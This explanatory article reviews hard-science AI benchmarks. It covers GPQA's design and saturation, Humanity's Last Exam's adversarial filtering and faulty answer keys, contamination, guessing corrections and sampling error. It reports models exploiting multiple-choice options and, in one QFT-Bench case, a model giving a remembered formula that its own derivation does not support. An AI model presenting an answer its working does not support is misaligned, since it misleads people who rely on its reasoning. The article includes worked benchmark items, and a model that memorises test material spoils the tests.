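# Hard-Science Benchmarks Built to Resist Retrieval and Pattern-Matching

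## What a hard science test for AI is meant to show

Researchers use hard-science benchmarks to compare how AI systems perform on physics, chemistry and biology problems. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the responses. Many tasks are closed-ended questions, which have one definite final answer such as a number or a formula. A grader (a program, another AI model or a person) compares each response with an answer key, and the score is usually the percentage that match.

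Ordinary exam questions make poor hard science tests for AI because most standard textbook problems are probably in a language model's training data, and many systems can also search the web. Designers have therefore looked for questions that stay hard under those conditions. GPQA, one of the best-known sets, consists of questions that non-experts mostly could not answer even with web access.

The designers of a hard science test already know the answers, so a model's score matters only as evidence about the model's abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", the ability people want to know about. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers, and the metric is an exact match with the answer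 key. Readers infer that a model has the ability if it scores high and lacks it if it scores low.

A model that has already seen the answers will score well whether or not it can solve the problems. A model can also score poorly despite a good deal of competence. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) graded models' solutions to olympiad-level physics problems separately on the final answer and on each step of the derivation. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right final answer to 28.1% of the problems but earned 49.6% of the credit for steps. Formatting errors can also lower a score. In QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory (the mathematical language of particle physics), Claude Sonnet 5 correctly found the two lowest-energy states of a model theory but received no credit because it had not put the answer in a box as instructed.

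### Four routes to a right answer

A test might ask for the acceleration of a solid ball rolling without slipping down a 30-degree slope. With gravity g at 9.8 m/s², the answer is 3.5 m/s². An AI system can reach that answer in at least four ways.

An AI model may be asked for the acceleration of a solid ball rolling down a slope without slipping. It can answer by retrieval, which means searching the web for the solved problem and copying the result. Without web access, it can still answer by recall, which means reproducing the formula a = (5/7) g sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope, because that formula occurred many times in its training data.

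A model can pattern-match without having seen the page or the exact formula. Suppose it has seen hundreds of problems about hoops and cylinders on slopes. Each solution divides g sin θ by one plus a number that depends on the shape (1 for a hoop, 1/2 for a solid cylinder). The model puts the number for a solid ball, 2/5, into the same template and gets 3.5.

Multi-step reasoning starts from the forces. Gravity pulls the ball of mass m down the slope with force mg sin θ, and friction f acts up the slope, so mg sin θ − f = ma. Friction also makes the ball turn. For a ball of radius R that does not slip, fR = (2/5)mR² × a/R, which gives f = (2/5)ma. Substituting this into the first equation gives a = (5/7) g sin θ, or 3.5 m/s².

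A grader that compares only the final number with the answer key gives all four the same mark. The difference shows when a detail changes, such as when the problem omits "without slipping" and sets the coefficient of friction at 0.1. Rolling without slipping on this slope requires a coefficient of at least (2/7) tan 30°, about 0.165. The ball therefore slides as it turns and accelerates at about 4.1 m/s², but the template still gives 3.5 m/s².

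In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions under other names. They define memorization as near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen. Their term "comprehension", which is close to pattern-matching, means an association between words and facts that survives a paraphrase. They reserve "reasoning" for a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. They also note that the same question can require different abilities in different models. A model trained on three school mathematics problems may have to work out the fourth, while one trained on ten thousand can complete the next by following a familiar pattern. So it makes little sense to call something a "reasoning question" without knowing what the model was trained on.

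None of these routes is a fault in itself. Abram (2026) argues in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that a well-designed research system should look up a known solution when one exists. The mistake is to treat the resulting score as evidence of reasoning.

One remedy is to check the working as well as the answer. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, which introduced QFT-Bench, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to check whether each correct answer followed from its derivation. Averaged over 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers did not. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge of a two-field theory, a quantity that depends on a parameter λ. Its expression simplifies to a central charge of 2 for any value of λ. The model then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and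 gave the correct λ-dependent formula, most likely from memory.

Familiarity can also spoil a sound derivation. On another QFT-Bench problem, the model Kimi K3 derived the charge the question asked for, then multiplied it by a factor to match the usual textbook convention. The problem specified a different convention, so the final answer was wrong.

The rate of unsupported answers was roughly 20 to 40% for the older Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest systems. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because a model could also write a flawless derivation around a result it remembered. Writing out steps may even help a model recall the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models recall answers better when they first write out related facts, and that this accounts for most of the benefit of reasoning on the questions tested.

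Abram proposes testing for retrieval by running a system with its web search switched off. If the score collapses, the benchmark was mostly testing retrieval, but a system whose score holds may still be recalling answers from memory. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested for recall by comparing medical questions whose text a model could reconstruct from memory with questions it could not. Across twelve models, accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on the reconstructable questions in multiple-choice form and 14.5 points higher without the choices. Recall may not explain the whole gap, since widely repeated questions may also be easier.

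### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem before computer scientists did, because they wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test score measures the trait, or "construct", it is said to measure. For a hard-science benchmark, the construct is usually something like scientific reasoning.

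A hard science test should rule out the possibility that the system found, remembered or guessed the answer. Contamination means that test questions or answers are in the training data or in what the system can look up during the test. A system can also guess correctly. Blind choice among four options earns 25% on average, and an answer that is a small whole number is not much harder to guess. Physicists who read model responses for *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) described some of them as "rampant guessing".

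Answer keys to very hard questions come from a few specialists, who can make mistakes. Nwadike and colleagues point to audits that found wrong keys in existing benchmarks, and note that correcting them can change models' scores and even their ranking. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a physicist who solves every problem scores about 95%. Because a wrong key penalises models that solve the problem, these errors distort scores more as models improve.

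A model's score depends on the grader as well as on its answers, as QFT-Bench shows by reporting scores from two stages of grading. A program first tested whether the model's formula was algebraically equal to the answer key. An AI judge then reviewed the answers that the program had not accepted, some of which were correct but used a different convention. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.0% after the first stage and 100% after the second, while Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 81.3% to 96.0%. With the program alone, Gemini would have led by 13 points despite having the lower final score. However, an AI judge can accept wrong answers.

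The evidence is thinnest on whether success carries over to scientific work. Abram objects that scientists also form hypotheses, notice mistakes and revise their approach, and that closed-ended questions exercise little of this. One missing skill is recognising that a problem makes no sense. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version that a changed value or assumption made physically impossible. The initial prompts did not warn that a problem might be impossible. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies, a weakness that an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that the step from score to ability and the step from ability to practical use each need their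 own support.

Construct validity can also be examined statistically. If tests of reasoning measure something distinct from tests of knowledge, they should rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within each group. In a related analysis, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. A benchmark's label is therefore weak evidence of what it measures, though these results do not prove that "reasoning" benchmarks measure knowledge. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things, and Desai and colleagues did not remove that general factor.

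### How often designers check

Bean and colleagues wanted to know how many benchmark designers ask such questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark.

Of these papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, though even an argument that the design better captured users' intentions could count. A human baseline, which shows how people do on the same tasks, appeared in 32.4%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested.

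These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own and all the hard-science benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. It describes practices in the field those benchmarks came from.

### Repeated attempts and sampling error

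Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers often run each question several times and report either mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, or pass@k, the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Take a benchmark of three questions, with four attempts at each:

| Question | Correct attempts out of 4 | mean@4 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
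|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole benchmark | 5 of 12 | 41.7% | 50% | 66.7% |

The pass@2 column uses a formula that, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced to evaluate computer code written by AI. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate for one question is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. For question B, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no correct answer, so the estimated chance of success is one in two.

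The same responses give a score of 42% or 67%, so a reader has to know which metric is reported. Mean@k estimates the accuracy a user gets from a single try. Pass@k shows what a model can get right in at least one of k tries, which is useful when a quick check can pick out the correct attempt, such as running code to see whether it works. For a science question with no such check, pass@k can greatly overstate the model's ability. A model that guesses blindly among four options has an expected mean@4 of 25% and an expected pass@4 of 68%.

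There is a further source of chance in the questions themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that the designers could have written. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is

√(p(1−p)/n)

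where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 30% accuracy p(1−p) is 0.21. With 70 questions the standard error is √(0.21/70), about 5.5 percentage points; with 2,500 questions it is about 0.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. A score of 30% therefore means roughly 19 to 41% on the small benchmark and 28 to 32% on the large one.

Sampling error is a particular problem for hard-science tests, because expert questions are expensive and the sets tend to be small. Repeating each question helps only partly, since it averages out the model's own randomness but not the luck in which questions were selected. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. Counting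 five attempts at 70 questions as 350 separate questions would give a standard error of 2.4 points, which is far too small.

If two models each score around 30% on separate samples of 70 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of almost 8 points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually reduces this error, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Even so, *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

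## GPQA: questions that non-experts with web access could not answer

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. David Rein of New York University and seven colleagues released it in November 2023. The name is short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", where "Google-proof" means that a capable person from outside the field could not find the answer by searching the web. The designers tested this by paying such people to look for the answers.

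The GPQA team designed the benchmark with AI oversight in mind. If an AI system one day knows more than its supervisors, they will need a way to tell its good answers from bad ones. Experiments on that problem require questions with trustworthy answers that a non-expert cannot easily check. The team therefore selected questions by how well people answered them, whereas some later benchmarks used adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that particular AI models fail.

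### How the team wrote and checked the questions

The question writers were contractors who held a PhD or were working towards one. They wrote questions in their own specialties, each with one right option, three plausible wrong ones and an explanation of the answer.

Another expert in the same field then tried the question without knowing the answer, read the writer's explanation, and commented. The writer revised the question, and a second expert answered the new version. The writers made no changes after that, so a flaw that only the second expert noticed could remain. One physics question kept its wording even though the second expert objected that it gave quantum states a property that belongs to quantum channels (the operations that change states).

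In the last step, three non-experts tried to answer each question. They had similar training in a different field, so a physicist might get a question on genetics. They could use the whole web except AI assistants, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

The team paid its contractors nearly $100 an hour on average, and the questions cost about $120,000 in all. That paid for roughly two hours of work per question: half an hour to write it, 15 minutes for each expert and 20 minutes for each non-expert. The non-experts spent longer than 20 minutes, partly because a right answer earned them a large bonus. Writers earned bonuses when the experts agreed with their answer and the non-experts missed it. Without such incentives, the non-experts might have scored low only because they gave up early.

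The team collected 546 questions for its largest set and dropped the weaker ones to form the main set of 448. AI developers usually report results on Diamond, a stricter selection of 198 questions. For a question to be included in Diamond, both experts had to answer it correctly, or one had to answer correctly and the other had to recognise afterwards that they had made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong.

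### Human scores, corrected for guessing

On the full set of questions, the experts picked the writer's answer 65% of the time. After reading the explanations, they admitted they were wrong in about a quarter of the cases where they had disagreed with the writer. Counting those cases as agreement adds about nine points, for a total of 74%. The non-experts scored 34%, and the best result with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was 39%.

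Blind guessing among four options earns 25%, so these raw scores make the groups look closer than they are. Suppose a person knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest. The expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

| Group | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, discounting mistakes they recognised | 74% | 65% |
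| Non-experts with web access | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 19% |

The experts scored about twice as high as the non-experts before the correction and more than four times as high after it.

The formula is crude because it treats every question as either known or guessed. It overestimates the knowledge of a person who can rule out two of the four options each time and guesses between the other two. That person scores about 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. It underestimates an expert's knowledge when a tempting wrong option leads the expert to do worse on a question than someone guessing at random.

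Public pages often report these baselines for the wrong set of questions. The *All evaluations* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists 65% and 34% as human scores on the 198 Diamond questions, but both figures come from the full GPQA set. The *GPQA* page from Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, likewise gives the 65% figure beside a program that runs only Diamond.

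The original validators cannot provide a fair baseline for Diamond either, because their answers determined which questions it includes. If all three non-experts guessed blindly on every question, they would score 25% overall. On the questions that at most one of them got right, they would average only 17%, even though those questions are no harder. The same selection inflates the experts' score. A fair comparison with an AI model on Diamond needs new experts who were not involved in the selection.

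### What the gap between experts and non-experts shows

The non-experts' result is good evidence that people could not quickly look up the answers in 2023. If the answers had been a few searches away, well-paid people with research training would have found more of them in half an hour. Few benchmarks had directly tested whether people could look up their answers.

The non-experts' failure is much weaker evidence of how hard the questions are for language models, which fail for different reasons. A physicist facing a question on organic synthesis may not know what half the terms mean or which of them to search for, and cannot learn the subject in half an hour. If a model was trained on much of the scientific literature, its training data included the terms, the standard reactions and many worked examples. The model may be able to recall every piece the question needs and only have to combine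 them.

An essay in the newsletter From the New World argues that GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark, because its selection procedure favors questions that intelligent generalists cannot solve. The essay attributes the experts' advantage on these questions to highly specific knowledge.

This is right about what the comparison can establish, since the two groups presumably reasoned about equally well. But the questions may still require reasoning. An expert may need both the relevant facts and several steps of calculation, and a non-expert who lacks the facts never gets as far as the calculation. The GPQA procedure did not measure knowledge and reasoning separately.

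### What models can do with the options alone

Multiple choice makes grading easy, but the options also give solvers information. One expert noted that a solver could answer the physics question with the faulty wording without doing the calculation, by eliminating the options that broke conditions any valid answer must meet. That takes some physics, but less than deriving the answer.

One way to measure such shortcuts is to hide the question and show a model only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option this way and tested it on held-out questions. It scored 34%, where chance is 10%, on SuperGPQA, a later and much larger benchmark whose makers used language models to extend the GPQA approach. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with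 ten options per question.

These figures do not apply to GPQA. Its designers took explicit measures against options-only shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and the training may have taught the small model to recognise their style. Without that training, the model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

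Models can score above chance without seeing the question by reasoning about the answer options, not just by using shallow shortcuts. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from SuperGPQA and two easier benchmarks, then read some of the models' written reasoning. All 12 scored well above chance. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question.

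On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, when a model inferred a question and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time. When the model answered incorrectly, the match rate was 9%. Inferring a question from four answer choices takes reasoning, but a chemist in a laboratory doesn't have answer choices to work from.

Reasoning first significantly improved the models' accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw only the answer options, and it helped in at least 25 when they also saw the question. On SuperGPQA, three of the models did about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately, but the gap widened when they reasoned first. So the models made more use of the question than their options-only scores alone would suggest.

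### What happens when the options are removed

Chandak and colleagues ran the reverse test on Diamond, showing the questions and hiding the options. Without their options, many multiple-choice questions make no sense ("which of the following..."), and others have several defensible answers. So two of the researchers went through all 198 questions and kept the 126 that both judged specific enough to have a single right answer.

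Each model wrote its own answer, and another language model compared that answer with the key. To check this kind of grader, the two researchers marked 792 Diamond responses by hand, spending about five minutes on each question and its four responses. Recent language models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

Scores on the 126 questions fell by more than 20% without the answer options, and the best model then scored 60%. The ranking also changed, and Llama 4 Scout, for example, fell a long way. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 60% score doesn't show what current systems can do. The experiment does show how much those models benefited from having answers to choose from.

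Blind guessing explains some of the drop. A model that can solve 60% of the questions outright and guesses among four options on the others would score 70%. The rest of the difference must come from other ways of using the options, such as eliminating some of them or noticing that a calculated number is not on the list.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, built the guessing correction into their measure. They took a model's accuracy with k options, A_MC, and its accuracy without them, A_FT, and calculated

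E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

E is zero if the model solves the same share of questions in both formats and guesses blindly on the rest. A positive E means the options helped more than guessing can explain. Across 15 benchmarks, models with more than about 50 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they began to reason.

Reasoning models were sometimes right with the options and wrong without them. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of these cases. In another version of the test, the models first reasoned without options and then chose from a list in which "none of the above" sometimes replaced the right answer. Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower.

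Diamond was one of the 15 benchmarks, but Raman and colleagues pooled the results. Diamond contributed at most 198 questions and other benchmarks up to 5,000 each, so it hardly affects the totals. The 126-question experiment is therefore better evidence about GPQA.

The order of the answer options affects scores on *GPQA Diamond*, which has no official order, so each tester has to choose one. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) rearranged the options and the position of the right answer, and most of the resulting changes in score were above five percentage points, or about ten questions. Many published comparisons between models involve smaller differences. Models did best when the right answer always came first. Shuffling the options separately for each question removes that systematic advantage.

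### Faulty questions and the highest possible score

The highest possible score on Diamond depends on how many of its questions are faulty, and the experts' answers give only a loose upper limit on that number. Experts agreed with the question writers on 74% of the full GPQA set, after discounting mistakes the experts recognised. That leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt, though some of these were probably sound questions that an expert got wrong without noticing.

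Diamond excludes questions where an expert's disagreement remained unexplained. A faulty question could still get in if the experts picked the answer in the key for a bad reason. To estimate roughly how many did, suppose that 26% of the 546 questions, about 142, were faulty and that two experts guessed blindly on each. Both would match the key one time in 16, so about nine of Diamond's 198 questions would be faulty, which would put the ceiling near 95%. Real experts do not guess blindly, and two people trained in the same field may share a misconception, so the true number of faulty questions could be lower or higher.

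The best AI models now disagree with the Diamond key on about seven questions. More than seven could be faulty, because a model can match a wrong key by guessing, by having seen the key in training, or by predicting the writer's mistake. Many mistakes are also harmless. A physicist who contacted the GPQA team about an error in the quantum question said that the keyed option was still recognisably the right one.

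0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a second-hand summary of an audit of GPQA and two other benchmarks, gives a higher error rate. It reports that up to 12% of questions were broken and that top models scored about 98% after the auditor cleaned the sets. The 12% is a maximum across the three benchmarks and includes formatting errors, so it is not an estimate for Diamond. If 12% of Diamond's questions were broken, that would be about 24 questions, and a model that missed only seven questions overall would have matched the answer key on at least 17 of the broken ones. The summary also describes a ceiling of 92 to 93% on Diamond, which several models have since passed.

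### From 39% to 96%

GPQA remained difficult for longer than many benchmarks of its time. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, compared with an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Corrected for guessing, the models' scores rose from 19% to 89%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran Diamond itself and got scores close to those developers reported, so inflated reporting does not explain this rise. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The reported and measured scores were 71.1% and 70.7% for Qwen 3, and 48.6% and 51.3% for Mistral Large. Each of these gaps is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison covers only one model per developer, and it cannot detect whether a model had already seen the questions,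 which would raise both scores equally.

By May 2026 Epoch AI considered GPQA finished. Its article *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as the main example of an obsolete type of benchmark, with text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of those features, for example by setting problems that nobody has solved yet.

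Testing organisations stopped using Diamond a few months later. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, last updated on 1 September 2026, the company no longer runs the test on new models. The page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. First and third place are 0.75 points apart, or about one and a half questions (scores can include fractions of a question when a tester averages several runs). At 95% accuracy, the standard error on 198 questions is about 1.5 points, twice that gap.

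On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results that the firm uses to rank models. It called Diamond "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". In the same update it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. The November 2026 version of the index still excludes Diamond, and its science score is based on two other benchmarks.

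The top score has barely moved since. GPT-6 Astra leads the firm's Diamond results with 96.3%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, which collects scores from other testers, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% in a run by Epoch AI on 17 October 2026. These models each miss perhaps seven questions, some of which may be faulty, so Diamond scores can no longer show which of two leading models is better at science.

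### Reasoning, knowledge or exposure

The scores alone do not explain why they rose 57 points in three years. Knowledge must be part of the reason, because GPQA's questions were selected to require specialist knowledge. But GPT-4's training data probably included much of the relevant textbook material in 2023, and the model still missed three questions in five, so having that material in the training data was not enough.

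Comparing related models on the same questions gives some evidence of reasoning, because a model that had only memorised the letter of each answer would gain little from thinking for longer. *VeRA* (2026), a study of automatically rewritten test problems, reports Diamond scores for 16 models, each averaged over five attempts. GPT-5.1 scored 86.4% at its high reasoning setting, while the version tuned for quick chat scored 69.9%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 79.9%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary Kimi K2.

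The comparison is imperfect because the versions differ in training as well as in how much they reason. *Thinking to Recall* found that longer reasoning can also improve recall, so some of the 16.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-5.1 may come from better recall rather than better deduction.

It is harder to judge whether earlier exposure to the questions has raised models' scores. The questions have been public since 2023, so copies may have leaked into training data. If models depended on remembering the exact questions, rewriting them should lower the scores. *VeRA* includes 871 rewritten versions of the Diamond questions, and the 16 models averaged 79.42% on them, compared with 79.27% on the originals. Individual models' scores rose or fell by a few points.

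This is weaker evidence against memorised answers as the main cause than it first appears, because language models, rather than experts or a calculation, checked the answers to the rewritten questions. If those models shared the tested models' mistakes, some wrong answers would have counted as right. The new versions also kept the multiple-choice format, which helps models answer. For these reasons *VeRA* does not treat the result as a test of familiarity. Pattern-matching with a method learned from a published solution could also produce equally high scores on both versions.

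## Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because AI models got them wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, released a first version in January 2025. They wanted to replace tests that no longer showed clear differences between models, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the best models already scored above 90%.

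Unlike the GPQA team, the HLE organisers used adversarial filtering, accepting a question only if the leading AI models of late 2024 failed it. This made the exam hard for models, but it also let through an unusually large share of questions with wrong answer keys.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers invited submissions from anyone with the expertise to write a question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

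The organisers' system tested each question on several AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, before any reviewer saw it. The system rejected short-answer questions that the models solved. The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser, because a model can pick the right option by luck. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

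Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the surviving questions in their own fields. Each question got one to three reviews, and the writer could revise it in response. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers chose the questions for the exam. The reviewers did not have to verify a writer's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA's experts had a harder job because they had to answer each question before they saw the answer key.

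About three quarters of the questions in the final set require a short answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. Another AI model compares each response with the answer key.

The submission rules were meant to exclude questions that a solver could look up. Each question had to be original or combine published information in a non-trivial way, and a quick web search was not supposed to turn up the answer. Writers could use their own unpublished research. But questions on very specific topics were also welcome, and the rules gave trivia and local customs as examples.

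After the first release, the organisers looked for remaining searchable questions. They tested models with and without web search, picked out the questions that a model answered correctly only with search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This check could catch only answers that the search tools of early 2025 could find, and search agents have since found more of the exam's answers online. Unlike GPQA's organisers, they did not pay non-experts to search for answers, and they reported no human baseline.

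The first release had about 3,000 questions. The organisers offered a bounty for reports of errors, and in April 2025 they finalised the current set of 2,500. According to Scale AI, they replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium.

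In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores were low largely by design, since both models were used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues attribute the points that such models did earn to randomness between attempts, and warn that small improvements near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The filter also puts the models used in it at an unfair disadvantage against newer models of equal ability, because the exam consists of questions the filter models already failed.

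### Hummingbird bones and a sliding block

The organisers designed the exam to test both "depth of reasoning" and "breadth of knowledge", as Scale Labs puts it. Two of the published sample questions show how different these can be.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons are supported by a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail. An anatomist who has studied that bone can answer immediately, but no one else can work out the number.

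The other is a mechanics problem. A block slides without friction on a horizontal rail, and a massless rigid rod of length R connects it to a second object. The block and the object each have weight W. The object starts balanced directly above the block, then tips over and swings down. The task is to find (T₁ − T₂)/W, where T₁ is the tension in the rod when it is horizontal and T₂ is the tension when the object passes directly below the block.

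Nothing pushes the pair sideways, so their total horizontal momentum stays at zero. When the rod is horizontal, the block is therefore at rest and the object is moving straight down. The object has fallen a distance R, so v² = 2gR, and its acceleration towards the block, measured from the block, is v²/R = 2g. The rod pulls equally on two equal masses, so each accelerates horizontally at g, and T₁ = W.

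At the bottom, the block and the object move in opposite directions at the same speed u. The object has fallen 2R, and the two share the energy equally, so u² = 2gR. Their relative speed is 2u, which requires an acceleration of (2u)²/R = 8g. The rod must also hold up the object's weight, so T₂ = 9W and the answer is −8.

A solver who recognises a pendulum and treats the block as a fixed pivot gets tensions of 2W and 5W, and answers −3. The problem requires only first-year physics, but the familiar pendulum method gives the wrong answer. A single HLE score combines questions like this one with questions about hummingbird bones.

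### Why the filter collects faulty questions

An adversarial filter keeps a question when the models' answers differ from the answer key, so it also keeps questions where the models are right and the key is wrong.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) have wrong keys. The models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter rejects 855 of them and keeps 95. It keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer never matches a wrong key. Faulty questions now make up 50 of the 145 survivors:

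0.05/(0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34%

The filter has made the error rate about seven times as high without anyone writing a worse question. The effect grows with the strength of the models:

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 84% |

The 5% and 90% are illustrative, but HLE's totals allow a similar estimate. In about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, the models failed the question. If 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had wrong answer keys and the models failed all of those, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. The estimate is rough because a writer could try several versions of one question, and each counted as an attempt.

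The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong answer key, but they sometimes will, either by making the same mistake as the question writer or by guessing. If all the questions had five options and a model matched a wrong key by luck one time in five, only 40 of the 50 faulty questions would pass the filter, and their share would fall from 34% to 30%.

It also assumes that reviewers catch no errors afterwards. To bring the share of faulty questions back down to 5%, they would have to remove 45 of the 50 without removing any sound ones. They are unlikely to manage that, because they can skip any solution that takes more than five minutes to check.

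The estimate also assumes that writers ignore the filter, which probably makes it too low. A writer whose question the models have just solved can change a detail and try again. The change may make the question harder or make it ambiguous, and either can help it pass the filter. Prizes of $5,000 for the best questions gave writers a reason to keep trying.

### The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

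FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 for its article *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer and the question writer's explanation. Human experts then reviewed a sample of 150 questions.

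The published literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers (standard error 3.7 points, 95% interval about 22 to 36%). It supported about half, and the remaining fifth or so depended on assumptions or opinion. FutureHouse blamed the exam's organisers for rewarding writers for questions that models got wrong while requiring little checking from reviewers.

Phan and colleagues addressed the criticism in a later version of their paper. They had already audited the exam across all subjects by having students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions. When a student disagreed with the answer key, the student, the question's writer and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. From this they estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers. After the FutureHouse audit, they had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated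 a rate of about 18% in those subjects.

The 18% figure depends on how the reviewers' opinions were combined. Sometimes one reviewer rejected an answer and another then supplied the missing evidence, such as a decades-old paper. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as disputed, the rate would have been 25%. The organisers note that this rule and its result are close to FutureHouse's, and 25% is well within the uncertainty of FutureHouse's estimate. So the two sides disagree more about how much dissent makes an answer wrong than about the questions themselves.

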